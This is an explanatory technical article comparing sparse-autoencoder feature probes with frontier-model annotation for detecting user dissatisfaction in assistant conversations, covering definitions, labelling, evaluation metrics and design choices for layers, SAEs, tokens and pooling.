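# Sparse autoencoder features as cheap classifiers for monitoring conversations, compared with annotation by frontier models

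## Two ways to label a conversation: reading activations and asking a model

Monitoring a chat assistant means sorting its conversations by some property, such as whether the user asked for medical advice or left dissatisfied. A busy assistant has far more conversations than its owner's staff could read, so software does the sorting. In model annotation, the owner gives a language model each conversation with written instructions and uses its answer as the label. The annotator is often a frontier model, one of the most capable general models available at the time, and the total cost grows with every conversation. An alternative, which its supporters say costs far less, is to run the conversation through a small language model and feed its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text, to a small classifier. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be placed between the model and the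 classifier. It is a network that rewrites the activations as a short list of active features, many of which match a concept that a person can name.

In an invented support chat, a customer tells a shop's assistant that her parcel is on its way to her old flat and asks for it to go to the new one. The assistant explains how to change the address in her account profile. She replies that the profile is already right but the order has the old address. The assistant apologises and lists the same steps again. She writes, "I did that. The ORDER." The assistant lists them a third time and adds a friendly closing line. Her last message is "ok never mind, I'll ring someone."

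She never insults the assistant or says she is unhappy, so a keyword search for complaints would probably miss her. Real cases can be even terser. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT conversations whose users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. One user's whole reaction to a draft Instagram bio was the word "SHORTER".

In model annotation, a model reads the parcel chat and a question about it, then answers in text, such as "YES", perhaps with a reason. The classifier receives only the chat and outputs a number between 0 and 1, say 0.73. Its owner set the question earlier by training it on labelled conversations. Changing the question requires new labelled conversations for the classifier, but only an edited sentence for model annotation.

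### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from a token's vector and the vectors of the tokens before it, and adds the result to that token's vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer, taken from the residual stream unless the text says otherwise.

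*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) describes Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, as having 32 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token. If the parcel chat is 120 tokens long, a single layer produces 120 × 4,096 = 491,520 numbers. The activation on "never mind" depends on everything before it, so it can contain information about the two earlier attempts. Activations could therefore show more than the words of the last message.

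Anyone reading activations has to choose a layer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) read the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the middle because they expected it to hold abstract concepts. They chose the residual stream partly because it is narrower than the inner part of a layer, so working with it takes less compute.

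None of the 4,096 numbers is likely to stand for "annoyed customer" alone. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single number usually responds to many different concepts. The standard account is the superposition hypothesis, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using a direction in the space for each concept, with the directions overlapping a little. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular.

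### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE tries to undo this mixing. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation h into feature strengths:

f(h) = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix with one row for each feature, b_enc is a list of offsets, and σ is a function that sets weak or negative values to zero. Feature number 17 is therefore strong when h points along row 17, and otherwise it is exactly zero. The decoder tries to rebuild the activation from the strengths:

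ĥ = W_dec f(h) + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts both halves to make the following as small as possible, on average over a great many tokens:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (penalty on active features)

The first term is the reconstruction error. For the penalty, Templeton and colleagues summed the feature strengths, each weighted by the length of its decoder direction, while *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) counts the active features. λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and the length of the list of active features.

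Without the sparsity penalty, a layer of 32,768 features could reproduce 4,096 numbers perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless to people. The penalty makes the network represent each token with only a few directions, which favors directions that recur as units in real text. Researchers hope that these units are concepts. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to about 34 million features, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

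An SAE learns features without being told which concepts to look for, and the features are named afterwards. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) describes the usual method, in which researchers show a language model ten phrases on which a feature is active and ten on which it is not, and the model writes a label. The label is a guess from these examples and can be inaccurate.

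The rebuilt activation never quite equals the original. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance (the spread of the activations around their average), leaving up to 35% unexplained. McDougall and colleagues, who build these tools, write that SAEs introduce error and miss some features.

A high percentage of variance explained can overstate how well an SAE reconstructs activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a few very large values can put nearly all the variance along one direction, so an SAE that reconstructs that direction scores well even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models they tested, this unexplained share was 12–33%.

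A low reconstruction error doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. The features they recovered were almost all common ones. This was a toy model with 100 dimensions, so the percentages won't carry over to a real model. But missing rare features matters for a monitor, because an unusual way of showing annoyance may have no feature of its own. A classifier would then have to detect it from a combination of neighbouring features.

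### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a vector from inside a language model as its input. The simplest kind is logistic regression. Given a vector v, it computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·v + b))

where w holds one weight for each number in v, w·v is the sum of the numbers each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. Training picks w and b so that p comes out near 1 for the conversations that someone labelled dissatisfied and near 0 for the others. The language model and the SAE stay as they are.

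If v is the activation itself, this is a raw-activation probe, with 4,096 weights for Llama 3.1 8B. If v is the list of feature strengths f(h), it is an SAE probe, with one weight per feature. Once the SAE is trained, the probe uses only its encoder, not its decoder.

A conversation has many tokens, but the probe takes a single vector, so the feature values must be combined across tokens. This is called pooling, and a common method is to keep each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose that in the parcel chat "user repeats a request" peaks at 4.0, "assistant apologises" at 2.0 and "user says thanks" at 0, and that training has given these features weights of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.9, with b = −2. The sum is 2.4 + 0.6 + 0 − 2 = 1.0, and p is 0.73. A real probe may use hundreds of features. If the feature names are right, a reader can see why this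 chat scored high, whereas the weights of a raw-activation probe can't be read this way.

An SAE computes its feature strengths from the activation, so they cannot contain any information that the activation lacks, and in practice they contain less. If an SAE probe does better than a probe on the activation itself, it must be because the information is easier to use in that form, for instance when there are few labelled examples or when the monitored conversations differ from the training data.

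The activations can come from a different model than the assistant that held the conversation. A company that rents its assistant from another firm usually cannot see the assistant's activations, but it can run a smaller model, called a sidecar model, alongside the assistant and read that model's activations instead. Jiang and colleagues make the same point about text analysis in general, that one model with its SAE is enough to analyse text written by any model. The company may not have to train an SAE either, because McDougall and colleagues released free SAEs for Google's open Gemma 3 models, including versions adjusted on chat data. The probe then detects how the sidecar model represents the chat and doesn't measure what happened inside the assistant.

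### Asking a model

For model annotation the whole apparatus is a piece of writing. An instruction for the parcel chat might read:

> Below is a conversation between a customer and a shop's assistant. Was the customer dissatisfied with the assistant's answers at any point? Look for repeated requests, corrections and abandoned tasks as well as open complaints. Answer YES or NO, give your confidence from 0 to 100, and explain in one sentence.

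And the answer might be: "YES, 92. The customer had to restate her request twice and gave up without a solution."

Existing systems already use prompted language models to label conversations. The detector in *TRACE* (2026), a method for improving AI agents, is a language model whose prompt lists signs of dissatisfaction such as repetition, negative sentiment and attempts to repair a misunderstanding. It returns a yes or no with a confidence score, and another model then looks for the cause in sessions that score above a threshold. Earlier work also favoured prompting over simpler tools. In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (2024), a study of frustrated users of a task-oriented dialogue system, a prompted language model did better than hand-written rules, which were precise but missed many cases. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language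 Models* reports a similar advantage over classifiers built on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a whole text.

Annotation by a frontier model requires no training set, and every label comes with a reason, though a plausible reason doesn't prove that the model based its label on it. Jiang and colleagues object that annotation becomes expensive at scale and that the answers can depend on the wording of the prompt.

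The two methods can also be combined. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) tests "prompted probing", in which the model is given the text with a prompt about the task, and a probe then reads the activations. Adding the prompt made the probes significantly more accurate on moderation, question-answering and sentiment tasks.

### Counting the mistakes

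Both methods make mistakes, and a table is the easiest way to learn the terms for them. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 conversations, 500 have a dissatisfied user, so the base rate, the share that truly has the property, is 5%. A monitor flags 800 of the 10,000.

| | Dissatisfied | Not dissatisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,100 | 9,200 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

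Precision is the share of flagged conversations that were dissatisfied (400 of 800, or 50%). Recall is the share of dissatisfied conversations that the monitor flagged (400 of 500, or 80%). F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.62, and drops sharply if either is low. The false positive rate is the share of conversations that were not dissatisfied but that the monitor flagged anyway (400 of 9,500, or 4.2%).

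The monitor wrongly flags only 4.2% of satisfied users, but they so outnumber dissatisfied users that half of its alarms are false. Accuracy is a misleading measure here. The monitor is right about 9,500 conversations in 10,000, but a monitor that never flags anything would be right just as often.

All these figures depend on the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. AUROC doesn't depend on any one threshold, because it is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen dissatisfied conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen satisfied one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC also doesn't depend on the base rate, so a classifier with a high AUROC can still have poor precision when the property is rare.

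For that reason some researchers report the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing scores the base rate. Saito and colleagues did so for 824 user messages, 17.8% of which followed a reply that the user had marked as dissatisfying. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached about 26% when it saw only the message, and a very small language model they had trained on the task reached 33%. The data set is tiny, and many of the messages that followed a dissatisfying reply may show no dissatisfaction. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a strong model's label as the truth.

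### Three claims about SAE probes

Classifying with features drew attention in 2024 with an informal note from Anthropic, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. In it, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues looked for prompts about biological weapons and asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. The case for using SAE probes in place of model annotation now rests on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

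Reading activations is much cheaper than asking a model. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* that its system for finding personal data in messages cost 10 to 500 times less than models of comparable accuracy. Jiang and colleagues, who used Goodfire's SAEs, report a saving of 2 to 8 times, but they were counting the tokens needed to find differences between collections of text. Neither figure measures the cost of monitoring conversations for dissatisfaction.

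SAE probes are also supposed to be more consistent than language models. This is true in a narrow sense, because a probe is a fixed formula that always gives the same score to the same activations, even when the score is wrong. Jiang and colleagues planted a few odd correlations in a collection of 1,000 texts and shuffled the collection ten times. A language model found the correlations in some orders and missed them in others. However, that test put the whole collection into one prompt, while a monitor would normally ask about one conversation at a time.

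The remaining claim is that SAE probes are accurate enough. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues report a macro F1 (the average of the F1 for each class) above 0.8 on safety-related tasks, better than classifiers on raw activations. In the table above, the macro F1 is 0.79 even though half the flags are wrong, because the F1 for satisfied users is 0.97. Whether a score around 0.8 is good enough therefore depends on the base rate and on what the company does with flagged conversations.

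## Defining user dissatisfaction and getting labels to train on

The base rate depends first on what counts as dissatisfaction. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) measured the sentiment of about 36,000 turns in a chat tool for software developers and found that only about 0.2% were extremely negative. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for friction, meaning anything that slows a user's progress towards a goal, and found it in 49.7% of 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi read conversations from WildChat, a collection of logs that people shared in return for free access to GPT models. In their sample, 30 of 34 second messages gave some feedback on the assistant's first reply, and praise was rare. Any of these could serve as a measure of dissatisfaction, so a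 company that doesn't choose a definition before training a classifier will get whichever one its labels reflect.

An unclear definition can also lower a good annotator's measured accuracy. In *Exploring User Dissatisfaction* (2024), Mahato, Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to detect dissatisfied users of Samsung's smartphone voice assistant. The classifier was based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, and trained on about 10,000 labelled sessions and 3.1 million unlabelled ones. They translated the unlabelled text into French and back, and penalised the classifier when its predictions for the two versions differed. Across 15 areas such as phone calls and alarms, it reached 91.3% accuracy, against 80.3% for GPT-4 without examples. Their "dissatisfied" label meant that the assistant had failed to carry out the task. On public data, where the labels were based on what users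 expressed, such as by rewording a request, the two were nearly equally accurate (97.2% against 96.6%). Some of GPT-4's errors on the Samsung data may therefore have been disagreements about the definition, though the public conversations differ in other ways too.

For Samsung, task failure was a sensible target. Developers fixed the failures that the classifier found, and the assistant's task completion rate rose from 83.1% to 92.6% in under two years. But task failure and answer quality both differ from dissatisfaction. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) conflates answer quality with satisfaction by estimating "human satisfaction" largely from a model's score for the assistant's replies. People can like bad answers, as in the experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), where participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals.

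### Four situations that look alike

In the parcel chat, the customer complained about the assistant's answers. Suppose she had instead opened with "Three weeks! Your courier is a joke", and the assistant had then found her parcel. A classifier that measures negative sentiment would still flag her, even though she was angry about the delivery. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) shows this problem in two product surveys, where positive comments were associated with high satisfaction but many people who gave high ratings also left negative comments.

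Or suppose she had written "No, the order, not the profile", and the assistant had then changed the address. Such corrections are common and often work. In Shao and colleagues' data, users tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. Shao and colleagues counted 61.8% of the outcomes as productive when users repaired a misunderstanding directly, and 81.5% when users challenged the model's reasoning. A correction is therefore evidence that a reply failed, but poor evidence that the conversation ended badly.

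A dissatisfied user may close the window after the first useless reply without complaining. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, examined 100,000 WildChat interactions and found that in 79% of the AI's failures the user gave no visible sign of a problem. Both work at a company, Bigspin AI, and recommend their categories of failure for product monitoring. Not all of these silent users were unhappy. One category, the "confidence trap" (reprinted in *A paradox of AI fluency*, 2026), covers users who accept a wrong answer and seem satisfied. We can't tell from the text alone whether a user who left silently was satisfied or fed up.

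### A definition for annotators

Saito and colleagues define dissatisfaction as an emotional reaction to a reply that the user perceives as failing their intent, preferences or needs. That describes the feeling well, but an annotator can't see a feeling. A definition for labelling has to name the evidence, for example:

> Label the conversation DISSATISFIED if at least one message shows that the user found a reply wrong, unhelpful or short of what they asked for. Evidence includes saying so, correcting the reply, asking again for something the assistant has already tried to provide, and giving up on the task. Anger at anything else and new requests do not count. Label every other conversation NO EVIDENCE. For each DISSATISFIED conversation, note whether the user eventually got what they needed.

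The parcel chat is labeled DISSATISFIED and unresolved. The customer who corrected the assistant and got her address changed is labeled DISSATISFIED and resolved, so a company that only wants to track conversations that ended badly can exclude hers. The customer who was angry at the courier and the one who closed the window are both labeled NO EVIDENCE. This label doesn't mean the customer was satisfied, since the group includes some unhappy people.

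The message "SHORTER", in reply to a draft Instagram bio, could be a new request, but under this definition it counts as dissatisfaction because a bio should be short and the draft was too long. "Now in Spanish" would count as a new request. In *WildFeedback* (2024), requests for revision made up half of the dissatisfaction signals that GPT-4 found, so the rule for such messages affects a large share of the labels.

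The other borderline case is a user who asks for something dangerous, gets a refusal and writes "useless". This counts as dissatisfaction too, since the label describes the user's reaction, whether or not the assistant was right. *WildReward* (2026) treats angry replies to correct refusals as noise, which makes sense because its labels are meant to measure response quality. The choice affects few conversations in ordinary chat logs. In the logs that Liu and colleagues studied, refusals made up less than 3% of the assistant's replies.

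### Thumbs-down clicks

Many assistants show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. These ratings come directly from users, so no outsider has to guess, but few users click. *Reading Between the Lines* found ratings in only 2% of conversations in the developer tool. At that rate, 200 of the 10,000 conversations in the earlier table would have ratings. Even if all 200 were thumbs-downs from dissatisfied users, 300 of the 500 dissatisfied users would have left no rating. A company that treated unrated conversations as satisfied would train on at least 300 wrong labels.

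Leaving out the unrated conversations avoids those errors, but the rated ones are a skewed sample. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which uses ratings of Claude's replies, notes that people may mainly rate replies that are notably good or bad. Some of the worst cases may also be missing. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), some participants given scenarios with harmful answers or technical faults skipped the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and looked for another way to report the problem.

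A classifier trained on thumbs ratings can also learn users' rating habits. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes models that predicted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a deployed chat system. Users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varied between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict ratings by recognising the activity. An SAE probe could do the same by giving a large weight to an "image request" feature, although someone checking the feature names might notice this.

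*Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Microsoft, 2024) treats users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as ground truth. Its method, SPUR, has GPT-4 read rated conversations and name up to three reasons for each rating. GPT-4 then condenses the reasons, batch by batch, into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction. For a new conversation, it decides whether each sign is present and, if so, scores its importance from 1 to 10. The overall score is the sum of the satisfaction scores minus the sum of the dissatisfaction scores.

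The main data set was 50,000 conversations with Bing Copilot, of which SPUR used about 400 for training. The other three data sets came from task-oriented systems and had about 60 to 80 training conversations each. The table gives F1 as a percentage, averaged over the classes and weighted by class size.

| Data set | SPUR | GPT-4 without examples | Best embedding-based classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
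| Bing Copilot | 75.4 | 68.3 | 73.3 |
| MWOZ (bookings) | 59.0 | 53.6 | 52.5 |
| SGD | 72.6 | 71.9 | 66.3 |
| ReDial | 66.3 | 57.0 | 58.3 |

On Copilot, the only general-purpose assistant tested, SPUR beat a linear model on embeddings by only 2.1 points, and GPT-4 without the learned signs did worse than that linear model. With more training data, a linear model using both the embeddings and SPUR's scores beat SPUR alone. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) reports better results than SPUR on three task-oriented data sets and suggests that a method for judging whole conversations may work poorly on single messages.

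The signs didn't transfer well between assistants. Learning new signs for each task-oriented system, instead of reusing Copilot's, raised F1 by 13% on average, and eight of the ten dissatisfaction signs for the booking system were new. A shop's assistant may therefore need its own list. During a week in production, Microsoft also found that users gave more of their positive feedback through thumbs and more of their negative feedback in their messages, so a monitor that learns only from clicks misses much of the dissatisfaction.

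### Human annotators

Annotators can label any conversation, whether or not anyone rated it. The usual measure of agreement between two of them is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two annotators each flag 5% of conversations, they would agree by chance on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of them. If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is only 0.47.

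Agreement between annotators seems to depend heavily on the question they are asked. In Liu and colleagues' study, two of the researchers labelled 54 conversations, deciding whether each message contained feedback on the previous reply. Their kappa was 0.70, or 0.74 when they also separated positive from negative feedback. For *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), paid annotators compared 175 pairs of dialogues and chose the one in each pair that the user would find more satisfying. They agreed on 47.4% of the pairs, a kappa of 0.189. The annotators and the material also differed between the studies, so the question can't explain the whole gap, but it is easier to judge whether a message corrects a reply than how pleased somebody was. Neither task quite matches the definition above, so a company would have to measure agreement on its own conversations.

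Annotators who agree with each other can still be wrong about the user. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), outsiders labelled the emotions in posts that the writers had already labelled themselves. The kappa between outsiders and writers ranged from 0 to 0.45. Language models did better than the outsiders on most emotions, but their agreement with the writers was still only low to fair.

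Asking users directly avoids this problem and shows how much the text leaves out. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), 90 Chinese users rated 6,474 replies from 1 to 5 while planning trips, gifts, recipes and courses. Ratings of 3 or less counted as dissatisfied. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, reached an F1 of 0.17–0.30 on the dissatisfied replies with various general prompts, and 0.37 with a summary of how the same user had rated earlier conversations. On a subset of 20 users, a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, did only slightly better than Qwen3-8B when both had this kind of summary, with an F1 of 0.416 against 0.405. But the models never saw the user's next message, which a monitor would normally have, and a rating of 3 may reflect a disappointment too mild for anyone to mention.

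### Labels from a frontier model

A frontier model can label far more conversations than a team of people, and it can apply a long written definition. The cases it misses depend on the task. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, whole conversations and asked it to mark every message with feedback. It found 35.9% of the messages with feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it marked were correct. A current frontier model would probably do better, but more context doesn't always help. When Saito and colleagues showed GPT-5.1 the assistant's reply as well as the user's message, its area under the precision-recall curve fell from about 26% to about 20%, close to the 17.8% expected from random guessing. In their example of an error, the model mistook a harmless change of topic for dissatisfaction. A probe trained on labels like this would learn to treat a change of topic as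 a sign of dissatisfaction.

*LLM-Rubric* (2025) compared a model's estimates of user satisfaction with human ratings. Asking the model directly for overall satisfaction gave worse estimates than always guessing the average rating. Asking eight narrower questions and calibrating the answers on human ratings gave about half the error of that constant guess. Annotation prompts should therefore ask about corrections, repeated requests and abandoned tasks separately, as the definition above does.

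Models also call a case undecided less often than people do. In the comparison of dialogue pairs in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, human annotators chose "about the same" in 22% of their ratings, while the two model judges called a tie on 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs. If the labeling prompt allows only yes or no, the probe will be trained on definite labels for cases that people find unclear.

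A voice assistant's activations may contain signs of frustration that its answers leave out. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) gave eight models spoken requests in a mildly frustrated synthetic voice. No model reported the frustration unless the words also expressed it, but the activations of the two open models carried traces of it. A probe trained on the models' own answers would learn to ignore those traces, while one trained on labels from people who had heard the voice might learn to use them.

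### Synthetic conversations

If dissatisfied conversations are rare, a company can use a language model to generate more. *CAUSE*, a study of task-oriented dialogue, does this because the usual test collections are heavily skewed towards satisfied users. It uses a model to rewrite existing dialogues so that the user's satisfaction changes, which adds dissatisfied examples without the cost of collecting and annotating new dialogues.

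The invented customers show only the kinds of dissatisfaction that the model tends to write. A prompt for dissatisfied customers may yield many who say outright that they are disappointed and few who write "SHORTER". The voice study has the same weakness, since one language model rewrote all its scripts and the frustrated wording follows that model's style. If all the dissatisfied examples are synthetic and all the others are real, the classifier may learn to recognise machine-written text rather than dissatisfaction. Generating both kinds with the same model reduces that risk. Synthetic conversations can fill particular gaps in the training data, such as anger at a courier, but they can't be used to measure how often anything happens among real customers or how well the monitor works on them.

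### Why agreement with the annotator is not accuracy

A probe trained on a frontier model's labels learns to predict that model's judgement. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Microsoft, 2024) took a similar approach. It used GPT-4 to label conversations for gratitude and for negative feedback, then trained logistic regressions on text embeddings to reproduce the labels. It evaluated these classifiers by how well they matched GPT-4's labels, which doesn't show whether the labels were correct.

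Suppose that a frontier model flags 500 of the 10,000 conversations and that 300 of its flags are correct. A probe that copies every label has an F1 of 1.0 against the annotator, but its precision and recall are both 60% when measured against the true labels. A probe that avoided 100 of the annotator's mistakes would be more accurate but agree with the annotator less. Random errors in the labels may partly cancel out in training, but the probe learns a consistent error, such as flagging every change of topic, as if it were part of the property.

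Only labels from another source can reveal such mistakes, and a quick check isn't enough. Shao and colleagues compared their model's labels with human ones on ten conversations for each property. With the first prompts, the model was right 56% of the time, and they revised the prompts until it got all ten right. Because they tuned the prompts on those same conversations, the final score is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. Even on new conversations, an annotator with 74% accuracy would get ten out of ten about one time in twenty.

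A company therefore needs a human-labelled test set that it doesn't use to train the probe or write the annotation prompt. Two annotators should apply the written definition separately, without seeing the model's label, and then settle their disagreements. Their kappa shows how much of the remaining error could come from the test labels. If some users agree to rate their own conversations, those ratings give a rough idea of what both annotators missed.

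The sample must include conversations that the monitor did not flag, because recall cannot be estimated without them. In the earlier table, the monitor flagged 800 conversations and missed 100 dissatisfied users among the other 9,200. If annotators label 400 of the unflagged conversations, they should find about four of those users, which gives an estimated recall of about 81%. By chance they might find two or eight instead, which would change the estimate to 90% or 68%. Because the estimate varies this much, annotators should spend most of their time on unflagged conversations.

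## From a conversation to a score: building the classifier step by step

Once a company has labelled conversations, it has to turn each one into a fixed-length list of numbers and fit a classifier to those lists. It must choose which model, layer and SAE to use, which tokens to include, how to pool values across them, how to select features and what type of classifier to fit. The studies below classified harmful prompts, personal data, topics and the like, but none tested dissatisfaction with an assistant, so their findings are starting points that a company should check on its own conversations.

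### Which model to read

A company that hosts its own assistant already computes activations for every conversation. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, trained probes on those activations and got a label from the same pass that starts the reply. A company that rents its assistant can't do this and needs a sidecar, a separate model that processes the conversation to produce activations. Goodfire used Llama 3.1 8B as the sidecar for Rakuten, and notes that adding probes to a sidecar that is already running costs very little.

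A sidecar may be preferable even where both are possible, because it can stay the same while the assistant changes. A probe's weights are specific to one model's activations. When that model changes, the company may have to collect new labelled activations, choose a layer again, and fit and check a new probe (Bakker and Louizos, 2026, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*). An SAE is also specific to one model, so an SAE probe would need a new SAE as well.

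Bakker and Louizos offer a way around this for raw activations. They describe each text by how much its activations differ in direction from those of 300 to 600 fixed example texts, which can be measured in any model. On average, a probe moved to another model kept at least 85% of the margin by which its AUROC exceeded 0.5, the level expected from guessing. AUROC did not drop on one set of exam questions, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.73 on a trivia set. The probe's inputs are also hard to interpret, because a reader learns little from a label like "distance from example 212".

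A sidecar is usually smaller than the assistant, so it might miss things. Gallifant and colleagues used SAE features from the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 to predict whether the 9-billion version would answer questions correctly. The smaller model's features worked nearly as well as the larger model's own, and sometimes better. But both models come from the same family, and larger models scored higher on the study's text classification tasks. A sidecar also lets the company put an instruction in front of the conversation before reading the activations, without changing anything the customer sees.

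### Which layer

Published choices of layer vary a lot. Goodfire read layer 12 of 32. Gallifant and colleagues compared an early, a middle and a late layer and got slightly higher F1 scores from the middle one. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, near the middle, because probes on raw activations did best there. Bakker and Louizos placed their standard raw-activation probes four-fifths of the way through the model.

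Choosing the layer where probes on raw activations do best may be unfair to SAE probes. A commenter on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* argues that a model may represent a concept with a few features at one layer but not at another, and that the wrong layer hurts a probe limited to a few features far more than a probe on the whole activation. A company should therefore compare several layers using the SAE probe itself, on labelled conversations reserved for comparing settings and kept out of the final test. Each layer needs its own SAE, so in practice the choice is limited to layers that have one.

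A classifier can also use several layers as input. Meyoyan and Del Corro combined all the layers and learned each layer's weight during training. This avoids choosing a bad layer but multiplies the number of inputs.

### Which SAE

Training an SAE takes far more text than training a probe, so most companies will start with a free SAE. Free SAEs are available for Gemma 3 and for two Llama models. Goodfire released the Llama SAEs with *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*.

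Kantamneni and colleagues compared many SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and found that the total number of features mattered little, while SAEs that allowed more active features per token gave better probes. This is slightly at odds with the purpose of SAEs, since a longer list of active features is harder to read. Goodfire suspects that size does matter. Its SAE had 32,768 features, 8 for each number in the activation, where most earlier work used 32. Goodfire expects larger SAEs to split one concept into many narrow features, which would generalise poorly when there are few training examples. This might explain Goodfire's good results, but so might other differences between the studies.

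The SAE's training text probably deserves more attention than how large the SAE is. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAE probes for harmful requests did worse than raw-activation probes on new kinds of attack. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. Bricken and colleagues saw a similar gain from adding more biology text to the training data of an SAE meant to detect biological weapons prompts, but not on prompts written by people.

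A feature that works well in one language may also work poorly in another. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that was active on the English phrase "living room" but inactive on its French translation. As a classifier for the phrase, it had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 on translated text. A company with customers in several countries should check how its chosen features behave in each language before relying on them.

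Chat models are trained on text with tags that mark who is speaking. Bricken and colleagues found that the data for the language model, the SAE and the classifier must either all include these tags or all omit them. If the company feeds a plain transcript to a sidecar trained on tagged chats, the features become less useful.

### Which tokens

The labels are based on evidence in the user's messages, which is a reason to read feature activations only on the tokens in the user's turns. Those activations still reflect the assistant's earlier replies, so a feature such as "repeats the request" can work.

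Assistant turns tend to be much longer than user turns. In one set of synthetic chats discussed below, the average prompt has 44 words and the average response 675. Pooling features over the whole conversation would therefore mostly describe the assistant's writing, and an assistant that drafts an angry letter for a contented user could activate the anger features. But the assistant's turns can also contain evidence about the user's mood, such as when it apologises three times. To use that evidence, a company can pool the features separately for each speaker and give the classifier both lists of values.

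Many studies read only the last token's activation, since it can draw on the whole text. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that a single activation holds a compressed and filtered version of what came before, and that pooling activations across positions can recover information no single position keeps. The last token is a particularly poor choice here because the labelling definition counts a complaint even if the assistant later resolves it. By the end of such a conversation, the user may be saying goodbye, and the activation may retain little information about the complaint.

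Goodfire split its texts into pieces of at most 128 tokens because activations get larger as the context grows, which can cause a probe trained on short texts to make errors on long ones. Splitting does little harm when detecting phone numbers, but it could remove the evidence of dissatisfaction. For example, a piece that contains "I did that. The ORDER." without the customer's earlier messages no longer shows a repeated request. It is safer to keep the context and train on conversations as long as those to be monitored.

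### How to pool

Suppose a feature has strength 4.0 on three tokens of a 120-token chat and is zero elsewhere. Its maximum is 4.0, its sum is 12 and its mean is 0.1. If the same three tokens occur in a 1,200-token chat, the maximum and the sum stay the same but the mean drops to 0.01. Dissatisfaction is often this brief, so averaging over a long conversation can make it hard to detect.

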